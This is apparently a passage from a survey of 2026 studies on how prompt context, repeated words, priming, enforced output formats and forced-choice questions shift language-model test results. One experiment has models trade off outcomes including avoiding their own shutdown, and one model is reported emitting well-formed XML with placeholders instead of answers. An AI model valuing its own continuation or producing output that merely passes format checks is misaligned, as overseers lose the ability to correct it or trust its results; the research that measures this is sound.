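Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, tested whether models take into account both a dictionary entry and the surrounding sentence. They gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns new English meanings. For example, the word for "programmer" now meant "apple". Nine models then translated sentences containing these words. One version suited the familiar meaning, such as a sentence about employment, and the other suited the new meaning, such as a sentence about ripeness.

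On average, the models used the new meaning in 64.29% of translations when the sentence suited the old one, and in 85.86% when it suited the new one. The sentence clearly shifted their choices in the right direction, but they usually followed the definition even when it made the sentence absurd. The models also differed widely, from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which used the new meaning in 24.65% of all its translations, to Gemma-3-27B, which used it in 97.97%.

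A sentence about ripe programmers makes sense if "programmer" is redefined as "apple", so the models might have used new meanings only because the familiar ones made no sense. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave words new meanings from the same category, so that both meanings fitted the sentence. The models still used the new meaning in 79.58% of translations. Without any definition, they gave the familiar translation 85.56% of the time in sentences that suited it and 71.00% in sentences that did not, so the sentence alone also had some effect.

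A small change in wording gives better evidence that the models weighed the definition against the sentence. When the prompt said that the word "may mean" apple instead of "means" apple, use of the new meaning fell to 39.41% in sentences that suited the old meaning and 75.28% in sentences that suited the new one. The gap grew from about 22 to 36 points. Some of that growth comes from moving away from the 100% ceiling, but the gap also grew in log-odds, from 1.22 to 1.54. The models relied more on the sentence when the definition was tentative.

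*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) examines a case where the right response is less clear. In the study, 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, with each pair shown in both orders. A neutral prompt gave no context beyond the user's need for the product. Other prompts added a cue that makes people focus on quality, such as browsing a curated specialty page, or on price, such as browsing a list sorted by price.

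On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a quality cue as after a price cue. They already leaned towards the premium version under the neutral prompt, and price cues lowered its share 2.8 times as much as quality cues raised it. A tester who compared only the quality cue with the neutral prompt would have found a much weaker context effect.

The cues also moved the models more when they had been undecided under the neutral prompt. Sun and colleagues found this in the log-odds of seven open models, so it isn't just a ceiling effect. It also means that γ varied between items, contrary to the simple formula with β and a single γ for the whole test.

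The shift in the models' choices resembled the shift in people's, but the reasons for it were mostly different. A quality cue makes people give more weight to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues varied prices and descriptions to test whether ten of the models did the same. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue.

### Deployment context compared with paraphrase

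In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, whereas most checks on a model's preferences vary only the wording or order of the options. They asked five models which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes", more democracy or a higher life expectancy. They posed the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In every case, the models could reason briefly before choosing A or B.

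For each model and trait, they compared the choices in every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. On one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, they ran the same kind of test for other changes:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the prompt (paraphrase) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

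The figure for temperature is about what chance alone would produce. Trhlik and colleagues handled option order differently, asking every question in both orders and, for these tests, using only the decisions that were the same in both (about 80% of the total). This keeps a position preference out of the results, but it doesn't show whether option order or deployment context has the larger effect.

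The choices differed between contexts in 31% of comparisons for the two factual traits and 40% for the four subjective ones. A model might reasonably judge "vibes" differently in a Reddit post and a school essay, but a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on where someone writes about it. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

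In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives, gaining money and avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes was stable across five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Random error inflates this ratio because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

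The bare question, which can look like a test, was not a neutral midpoint in either experiment. In the country test, all five models favoured the Global North more under the bare question than on average.

### A sentence that should make no difference

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) used contexts that give no information about the answer. Five open models chose "she" or "he" to fill the gap in 360 sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash". The gap refers to the customer, whose gender is unknown.

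Kumar and colleagues then added a sentence before it: "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair", or the same sentence with "he". The pronoun refers to the technician, so it gives no information about the customer. For comparison, they also added unrelated sentences without pronouns, such as "The sky is blue." More than 99% of the responses were valid in every condition, which rules out compliance as an explanation.

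All five models tended to give the customer the technician's gender. The unrelated sentences had a much smaller effect in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. In single sentences, four models' choices correlated with how feminine people consider each role. Adding the sentence with another pronoun removed this correlation in three of them. In Llama, a weaker correlation remained, but only after a "he" sentence. A measurement of gender stereotypes made with isolated sentences may therefore not apply once a conversation contains another pronoun.

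A model could produce these shifts without drawing any conclusion about the customer, simply by repeating the last pronoun it had read.

### Repeated words

Language models raise the probability of words that have already appeared. Niu and colleagues put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. This made the random word a more probable answer in all five models they tested. Words from the context typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt could multiply it by 10 to 100. False statements raised the probability of their words more than true ones did, so meaning also had an effect.

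The effect also applies to whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the context "Paris is part of France" made that sentence a more probable answer to the question of which country Tokyo is in, and made "Tokyo is part of Japan" less probable.

The control for repetition is therefore a context that contains the answer word but gives no reason to choose it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study of conformity includes such a control. The models first wrote their own words and chose from four listed ones. They then chose again after reading the answers of up to ten invented participants, who all gave whichever of the two compared words the model had chosen less often.

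With ten participants, the share of that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if it was one of the model's own frequent answers. For words the model had never written, the rise depended on how close they were in meaning to its favourite: 30 points for near-synonyms, 24 for words with a partly similar meaning and 0 for words with a very different or opposite meaning.

One sentence mentions stories of a "______ view" from a summit. When answering alone, GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular", but after two participants had said "spectacular", it chose that word in 99 of 100 trials. It never chose "obstructed", even after ten participants had. For a given number of participants, "spectacular" and "obstructed" appeared equally often in the prompts, so the model was not simply copying the most repeated word. In one case a model moved away from the group, choosing "deserted"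 43% of the time alone and 2% of the time after ten participants had chosen it.

With only 100 trials, this control can't detect small changes in probability. If repetition raised the probability of "obstructed" from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the word would appear in only about a tenth of 100-trial runs. The same boost could change many answers if the word were already almost as probable as the favourite. Repetition may therefore explain part of the shift towards "spectacular", even though it had no visible effect on "obstructed".

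Wu and colleagues tested repetition more directly by printing the new definition several times in a row. The new meaning appeared in 75.07% of translations with one copy and 71.65% with five. The position of the copies had more effect than their number. With one copy before the instructions and another after the sentence, the share was 86.56%.

Kumar and colleagues tried to rule out repetition statistically, with a method called Contextuality-by-Default. They took two sentences, one with a gap for the technician and one with a gap for the customer, and used them in both orders. The sentence that came first had its pronoun filled in, and the model filled the gap in the other. Count "she" as +1 and "he" as −1, and write *T* for the technician's pronoun and *U* for the customer's. The product *TU* is +1 if the pronouns match and −1 if they don't. With angle brackets for averages and the numbers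 1 and 2 for the two orders, the measure is

$$\Delta C = \big|\langle TU\rangle_1 - \langle TU\rangle_2\big| - \Big(\big|\langle T\rangle_1 - \langle T\rangle_2\big| + \big|\langle U\rangle_1 - \langle U\rangle_2\big|\Big)$$

The term before the minus sign measures how much the match between the pronouns depends on the order of the sentences. The part in large brackets measures how much each pronoun's own frequency depends on the order. The formula subtracts these marginal effects. If anything is left over, the two pronouns are linked in a way that changes in their separate frequencies can't explain.

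Suppose that half the opening sentences contain "she", and the model copies the opening pronoun 90% of the time in both orders. The average product is then 0.8 in both orders, "she" and "he" remain equally common, and Δ*C* is zero, so copying at a constant rate doesn't raise Δ*C*. If the model instead copies 90% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, the average products are 0.8 and −0.2, and Δ*C* is 1. Kumar and colleagues found that the share of the 180 sentence pairs with a Δ*C* above zero ranged from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4.

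They conclude that simple repetition can't explain these cases, but the test only rules out copying at a constant rate. A model that copied 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other would still be copying, yet its Δ*C* would be 0.6. The result also depended on the order of the two options. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs passed the threshold when the masculine pronoun came first in the list, but only 3% when the feminine one came first.

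The formula in the paper's appendix calculates the average product by multiplying the two separate averages, so Δ*C* can never be above zero. The reported percentages presumably come from the joint frequencies of the two pronouns instead. These percentages show that the pronoun effect varies between sentences and orders, but they are weak evidence that the effect involves more than repetition.

### Familiar associations

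A related word in the context can also make an answer more probable, an effect psychologists call priming. For instance, "doctor" makes "hospital" more likely whether or not the text is about medicine. To measure this, a tester can replace only the related word and keep the answer words and the information needed to answer the same.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) keeps the answer format fixed and changes the context with made-up definitions. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model is asked for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favors "hospital". In the control prompt, the glossary defines "class" as "forest", and the question is about "class". The word "forest" appears equally often in both prompts, so repetition can't explain a difference in results.

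Wang measured the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". In Gemma-2-2B, the difference was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the old association reduced the right answer's advantage by 8.75. "Forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so a tester who looked only at the model's written answers would have seen no effect. Across all 11 models, the average reduction ranged from 1.31 to 2.71. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, the reduction was larger when the model had a stronger default preference for the tempting word.

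The pronoun study has no control of this kind. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" rule out the effect of simply adding text, but "she" may also prime the model's associations with women. A sentence that revealed the technician's gender without a pronoun, for example through a first name, would help separate this priming from repetition of the pronoun.

### Obedience to a cue

Finally, a model may treat part of the context as an instruction. Users often want this, but it doesn't show that the model can work out the right answer from the facts. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the same definitions with different instructions. The models used the new meaning in 84.46% of translations when told to follow the definition, 81.96% when given only a dictionary entry and 59.70% when told to ignore new definitions. In the last case, seven of the nine models still used the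 new meaning more than half the time, so following instructions can't fully explain the results.

Reasoning had opposite effects on different models. When GPT-5.5 could reason before answering, its use of definitions that it should have ignored fell from 29.08% to 0%. When two Qwen3 models could reason, they used the new meaning in nearly every translation, including when told to ignore it. A higher rate of using the context is therefore not always better.

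In the shopping study, some cues came close to instructions. Telling the model that the purchase "feels like a reasonable treat" had the largest effect, with premium choices 248% more common than after the matching price cue. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account had the smallest effect, at 36%. A consistent shopper has no clear reason to spend more with a gift card, because the user keeps any unspent balance either way.

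Sun and colleagues also ran a version with no cue in the final question. Before that question, the model saw eight example problems about other products, with no choices it could copy. As the number of examples with quality cues rose from zero to eight, the share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. This increase cannot be explained by the model copying an earlier choice or obeying an instruction about the current purchase, though the examples could still have primed it to think about quality.

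For the lift item, a tester could use these controls:

| Possible explanation | Control prompt | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The guest is in Chicago, and the message also mentions a ski lift | "Lift" becomes more probable |
| Association | The guest is in Chicago and has booked the London Suite | "Lift" becomes more probable |
| Obedience | The prompt never names London or Britain but says that the hotel overlooks Trafalgar Square | "Lift" becomes more probable only when the prompt also asks for British English |

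The tester should compare the log-odds of "lift" in each prompt with its log-odds for an ordinary message to Chicago. The written answers alone might not show an effect, because "lift" is so rare to begin with.

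## What happens when the output format is enforced

A tester can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding. In constrained decoding, before the model generates each token, the program that runs it works out which tokens could still lead to output in the right format and blocks the rest.

Enforcement removes most invalid responses, so *v* rises towards 1. Whether β and γ stay the same is harder to establish, because an enforced format normally comes with an instruction to use it. A comparison of free text with enforced JSON therefore measures the combined effect of the instruction and the enforcement.

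### Blocking one token at a time

When every allowed answer is a single token, blocking the other tokens can't change the ratio between the answers, as noted for the ratio test. Longer answers lose this protection. Suppose a tester accepts only "service lift" and "elevator" for the gap in the message to the London guest, and the model has these invented probabilities:

| Answer | First token | Rest of the answer | Whole answer | Share of valid answers | Share under blocking |
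|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| service lift | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 23% | 75% |
| elevator | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 77% | 25% |

Suppose the program accepts only "elevator" and "service lift". The model starts with "service" three times as often as with "elevator". After "service", it would write "elevator" nine times out of ten, but the program blocks that word and leaves only "lift". Every output that starts with "service" therefore becomes "service lift", and a model that strongly favours the American word appears to favour the British one. Always taking the most probable token doesn't help, since the output would then be "service lift" every time.

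A tester could get the undistorted 23% and 77% by letting the model answer freely and discarding every invalid output, a method called rejection sampling. In this example it would waste 87 of every 100 runs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives this inefficiency as the reason for constrained decoding.

The distortion arises because blocking ignores what the model would have written later. Let Φ(*y*) be the probability that the model, if it continued freely after token *y*, would end with a valid answer. To keep the right proportions, the program should choose each allowed token with probability

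$$P(y \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(y)\,\Phi(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,\Phi(y')}$$

Here Φ is 0.10 for "service" and 1 for "elevator", but blocking treats both as 1. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that blocking is exact only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens.

In log-odds, the error in the example is ln(1/0.10), or 2.30, in favour of "service lift". If the error were the same in every context, it would look like a default preference. Blocking can also hide a context effect. If a London address made "lift" more likely after "service", the enforced answers would not change, because the program allows no other word there.

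The error can grow with the length of the answer. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five-digit strings of zeros and ones, where any string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking invalid digits gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

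These distortions also occur in real models. Nie and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B small sets of 3 to 24 permitted JSON outputs. Blocking put between 17% and 68% of the probability on the wrong outputs, compared with 52% in the lift example. Computing Φ exactly is impractical for most formats, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from information that the blocking program already has. On average, the estimates reduced the divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five, and they made generation at most 1.25 times slower. However, a tester can't work out from these probability figures how many right answers become wrong.

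### The request and the enforcement as separate costs

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared free-text answers, formats requested in the prompt, and the JSON modes that companies offer, which they assumed work by blocking tokens that would break the format. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks but often raised them on classification tasks, where a short list of permitted answers can prevent errors.

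The order of the fields caused some of the losses. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. In some other cases, invalid outputs explained little of the loss. Llama 3 8B lost 38 points with JSON on the same task, although only 0.15% of its outputs could not be parsed. But 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON outputs on school maths problems could not be parsed, so invalid outputs probably explain much of its fall from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the fields.

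These comparisons did not separate the effect of enforcing the format from the effect of the prompt. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated them by running identical prompts with and without enforcement. It tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems, science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. It gave credit for correct answers regardless of their format.

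| | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | – | 55.7% | 92.2% |
| Right answers, valid or not | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came when the format was requested. Enforcing it made many more outputs valid but didn't make the models any better at the tasks. If valid and invalid outputs were equally often right, strict scoring, which counts invalid outputs as wrong, would give about 32% with the request and 51% with enforcement. Enforcement would then appear to add 19 points, even though it slightly reduced the number of right answers.

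Part of the apparent format tax can also come from the scoring method. Lee and colleagues first scored the maths problems with a program that extracted and compared answers, and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. The program rejected correct answers such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the reference was "3,5,7". When they used an LLM judge instead, the measured loss fell to 6.6 points.

Enforcement lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but some effects were much larger. For the maths problems in JSON, Lee and colleagues' results show an average loss of 6.6 points from requesting the format and another 4.3 from enforcing it. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Requesting XML lowered its maths score by 2.7 points, but with enforcement it scored 59.4 points below free text. Many of its outputs were well-formed XML with a placeholder where the answer should have been, such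 as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." An older model, GPT-5-nano, did not have this problem with the same prompt.

Most of the accuracy lost under an enforced format may come from changes in how much the model reasons. In 71% of the pairs that Lee and colleagues compared, the structured output was shorter than the free one. Right answers most often became wrong when the output became much shorter or much longer. When the models first answered freely and then put their answers into the required format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or no accuracy even when they answered directly in the required format.

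But in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems from the same maths benchmark fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. A prose prompt that asked for the same details without JSON gave 80.7%, so the extra instructions explain only a small part of the loss. All the outputs could be parsed, but many ran out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points, and its loss persisted when Fan gave it four times as many tokens.

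Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so only models near their limits lose accuracy. This is hard to test without an independent measure of spare capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost no accuracy, although its free-text accuracy was 89.3%, nearly the same as Haiku's.

Fan's results for GPT-4o-mini also show that stricter enforcement does not always lower scores more. The model scored 60% in free text, 51% in a mode that enforces valid JSON but no particular fields, and 34% when the prompt asked for the long template without enforcing it. It scored 10% when the software forced it to submit its answer as a function call, because it then wrote no reasoning beforehand. The content a format allows seems to affect the score more here than whether the software enforces the format.

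### Default answers in JSON

Questions with no right answer show more directly whether a format changes a model's default preferences. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to name something in each of 30 categories, such as a tree, a colour or a fruit, and also to "Pick a word." The open-chat prompt asked for only one word, while the other prompt asked for JSON with the word in a single field but didn't enforce the format. Nearly all the JSON replies were usable, so invalid responses can't explain the differences in answers.

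The models' answers became more alike. "Serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% of the answers to "Pick a word", and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Parikh also measured how unusual each answer was compared with the other models' answers, on a scale where an answer half as common scores one bit more. The average fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58. For 28 of the 31 prompts, the most common answer stayed the same and usually became more common.

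Parikh then looked for answers that one model gave repeatedly but most others did not. Four runs per prompt produced 144 candidates, and he ran each another 20 times in each format to rule out chance. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of the 144 cases, and 29% reverted to the answer most common among all the models. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, named mango as its fruit in all 20 chat runs and apple in all 20 JSON runs.

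The JSON format also created defaults. In JSON, Claude Fable 5 always chose "cerulean" as its colour and named "carpenter" as an occupation 90% of the time. It never gave either answer in chat. A tester who measured these defaults in only one format would be wrong about the other.

Some of these changes may come from rewording rather than from JSON itself, since defaults in free text also change with the wording of the request. Parikh used only one wording per format. His results for other formats suggest that not every extra instruction makes answers more alike. XML had about the same effect as JSON, but YAML and CSV had no significant overall effect, and square brackets made answers slightly more varied. However, these averages can't show whether a paraphrase would also have produced "cerulean".

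Parikh also enforced the JSON format for the 36 models that supported enforcement. The average was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with the JSON request and 1.53 with enforcement, so almost all of the change came from the request. This is a mild test of blocking, because the enforced format presumably fixed only the punctuation and field name around a freely chosen word. A format that limits the word itself, as in the "service lift" example, could distort the answer much more.

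### Banning a word or a comma

Even a small restriction can change the content of an answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked seven chat models for explanations, advice and comparisons while banning items such as commas or the word "the". For most bans, the models obeyed in more than 90% of their answers. Judges who compared the answers with unrestricted ones rated them 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. Ten human raters found similar losses in the three models they assessed.

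The restricted answers were shorter and left out information. In a sample from three models, they contained 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers. Some of that gap would appear between any two answers to the same question, because the second might make different but equally good points. This objection applies less to the ratings, because the judges saw both answers in full.

The models could write fuller answers without the banned item. When they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to follow the ban, they kept 59% to 96% of the unrestricted length, compared with 13% to 52% when they had to follow the ban from the start. Base models showed no consistent loss from the bans, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the effect to training models to follow instructions. The effect is also easy to miss when answers are rated separately. For one model, a judge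 found a drop of only 3.5% that way, but 23% when it compared the answers in pairs.

Answers can stay just as informative under a ban. In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five related words, and the others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play it in Italian with 194 cards. Google's Gemma-3-4B avoided the forbidden words and words related to them in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the ban. The share rose to 91% when the prompt stated the ban, and to 96–98% when a program blocked the words.

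With blocking, the target stayed about as easy to guess from the description. When Gemma also did the guessing, its ten most likely answers included the target for 11% of the descriptions written with a prompted ban and 17% of those written with one form of blocking. Human guessers were right 23% of the time with prompted bans and 38% with blocking, but they made only about 160 guesses across all conditions, so that difference could be chance. Still, there is no sign that blocking made the descriptions worse. All the descriptions were limited to 30 words, so there was little room for the loss of length and detail that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found.

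Blocking also didn't ensure a playable description. Most of the remaining failures contained the target word itself, which the program had not blocked. Even with blocking, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced acceptable descriptions only about 82% of the time when it could not reason first. The program could be too strict as well. On one card the forbidden phrase was the Italian exclamation "per la miseria", and one version of the program blocked 2,171 tokens because they overlapped with "per" or "la".

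### A valid format that stopped a model from choosing

In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026), Google's MedGemma-27B sorted microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three most likely types with probabilities, and another asked for probabilities for all nine, but neither format was enforced. The type with the highest probability was counted as the model's answer.

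In a pilot with 100 images, two versions of the nine-type prompt scored 11%, no better than guessing. In the full run of 10,004 images, accuracy was 22% when the prompt asked for nine probabilities and 38% when it asked for the list of three. Asking for more numbers seemed to make classification much worse, though accuracy in the full run stayed above chance.

However, the nine-type prompt also differed by ending with a ban on commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer. To separate the effects of the two differences, Sinhal and colleagues wrote a version that asked for nine probabilities without this ban, and ran it on 1,800 images with enough tokens to finish each response.

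| Requested output | Valid responses | Accuracy of valid responses | Answers on the most common type | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three most likely types | 99% | 38.7% | 26% | 37 |
| Nine probabilities, with the ban | 93% | 17.8% | 82% | 86 |
| Nine probabilities, without the ban | 86% | 38.2% | 21% | 480 |

Removing the ban restored the accuracy, so the number of probabilities was not the main problem. With the ban, the model chose one type in 82% of its answers, although the nine types were equally common in this sample. It had a strong default preference and responded little to the image. The ban also made more responses valid, so a tester who chose between the two nine-type prompts by compliance would have picked the much less accurate one.

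It is still unclear which part of the ban lowered accuracy. Outputs were longer without the ban, which suggests that the model needed to reason. But the list of three reached the same accuracy in only 37 tokens, so reasoning may be unnecessary when the format requires a choice. Testing one prompt that forbids only reasoning and another that forbids only a chosen answer would help to settle this.

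The results also fit poorly with Fan's explanation. With the list of three, Mistral-Small-3.1 was about as accurate as MedGemma, but the nine-type prompt with the ban lowered Mistral's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, compared with more than 20 for MedGemma. If spare capacity explains the difference, accuracy on the task is not a good measure of spare capacity.

### What full compliance guarantees

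If every output is valid and the scorer matches answers correctly, the score equals the model's accuracy in that format, and there is no gap between the lowest and highest possible true scores. An engineer whose software needs JSON can use the score directly. The score doesn't show what the model would have answered in free text, and dividing by *v* can't recover this, because *v* is 1 and the division changes nothing.

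A valid output may also contain no real answer. GPT-5.4-nano's placeholders satisfied the XML rules. Most of MedGemma's invalid responses gave all nine types a probability of zero, and they would have been valid under a format that required only nine numbers. Enforcement also can't guarantee a complete output if the model reaches its token limit before closing the structure, which may be why 7.8% of the enforced outputs in Lee and colleagues' study were still invalid.

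A tester can measure what a format changes by running the same items in free text, with the format requested, and with the format both requested and enforced, then scoring all three by content. The difference between the last two scores shows the effect of blocking. Measuring the effect of the request takes a separate control, such as Fan's prose prompt with the same details. If the permitted answers are longer than one token, the tester should also discard invalid outputs from the unenforced run and compare the proportions of the remaining answers with those under blocking. In the "service lift" example, this comparison would reveal the distortion, since "service lift" would make up 23% of the answers in one run and 75% in the other.

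## Writing an answer versus choosing one in tests of knowledge and language

Suppose a model is asked for a message to a guest in London. It picks "lift" when the prompt lists both "lift" and "elevator", but uses "elevator" when it writes the message itself. Researchers disagree about which result to believe.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that forced choice can reveal knowledge that a written answer hides, because it lowers "task demands", or difficulties unrelated to the ability under test. They borrow the idea from research on children, which shows that infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, before they can say the word. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue instead that multiple choice is poor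 at testing generation, does not match how people use models and does not fully test knowledge. They prefer tests in which the model constructs and explains its own answer.

### Task demands in earlier models

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other is to quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. If the model's answers reflected its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

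Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave better scores than prompting them, and the less a prompt resembled plain text continuation, the less its results correlated with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical rule.

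Hu and Frank then tested whether weaker models suffer more from task demands. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, patterns of digits to continue and trick problems to solve. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is 3 dollars, but the correct price is 1.50. Hu and Frank either had the models write an answer or, for forced choice, compared the probabilities the models gave to a fixed set of answers. The prompt did not list these answers, so forced choice narrowed the possible answers without giving the models clues.

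The advantage of forced choice, measured in log-odds, tended to be smaller in larger models, though the trend was statistically significant only for the digit patterns. The advantage also shrank during the training of one model, OLMo 7B.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model can produce a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest. Then

$$\text{forced-choice accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1-k}{n}$$

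The gap between scores for choosing an answer and writing one is largest for the models that know least, even if they have no hidden knowledge. Choosing the right answer can be weak evidence that a model knows it. On the trick problems, the small models slightly preferred the right answer to the intuitive one, but they much preferred other, stranger answers to both.

Hu and Frank's comparison of prompted grammar judgments with direct probabilities avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50% accuracy under both methods. The gap between the two methods also shrank as models got larger, but the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

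### Forced choice overtakes probabilities

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested models on which word to stress in a reply. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs, marked the stress in eight ways, such as capitals and bold type, and tested 17 post-trained models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He compared the probabilities of the two sentences, asked a forced-choice question about which was better, and asked a yes/no question about each one separately. He asked the forced-choice question with the sentences in both orders to cancel any position preference.

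The probabilities beat chance in all 17 models and beat both kinds of question in the smaller ones, as expected from Hu and Levy's results. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, forced choice beat the probabilities by a wide margin. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one prompt and 91.7% with another, the two best results in the study.

Pasternak argues that models rarely stress words without being asked to, so both sentences are unlikely outputs and their probabilities are a poor guide. In forced choice, the model only has to read the sentences. To test this explanation, he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, such as "#:%" before the stressed word and "%:#" after it. Accuracy fell more when measured by probabilities than by forced choice, and the number of cases in which forced choice was significantly better rose from 5 to 12.

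This supports his explanation, but both sentences in a pair contain the same markers, so much of the penalty should cancel out, as it did for White and Arase's rare words. Seeing the sentences side by side may matter more, because it gives the model a clue that only the stress differs. Pasternak also suggests this, and it may partly explain why forced choice generally gave better results than the yes/no questions, which lack that clue.

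As Hu and Levy warned, a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, and neither is a low score from probabilities. Probabilities are still the safer measure for small models. Testers of large post-trained models should use both methods, especially if the test sentences are unlike what the model normally writes. White and Arase's grammar test also supports this, since the post-trained Gemma-4-31B did far better when they asked it about each sentence than when they used its probabilities.

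Neither method fully separates the context effect from a default. When Pasternak removed the context, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some stress patterns are more likely regardless of the question. A tester could estimate β and γ separately by also using each pair with a second question, such as "What did Phil give to the senator?", for which the other sentence is correct.

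### What the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. The last column below excludes lucky guesses, assuming the model is equally likely to pick any option when it can't identify the answer.

| Test | Expected from guessing | Accuracy from options alone | Share identified without guessing |
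|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make the right answer harder to guess. But a language model wrote the extra wrong options, and this seems to have made the right answer easier to spot.

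These figures show that the clues exist, but they don't show that every model uses them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Some newer models can use the clues without such training. In Ovcharov's test, GPT-5.6 picked the right option about half the time without seeing the question.

Options can also help a model that does use the question. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically work out their own answer first, then try again or check each option if that answer isn't listed. A model that has to write its answer has no list to show that its first attempt was wrong.

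A list might also help just by showing what kind of answer the tester wants. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, checked this with Qwen3-8B and factual questions in nine languages. The model had to write its answer in every case, but the prompt listed different candidates:

| Candidates in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three wrong answers | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated answers | 32.1% |
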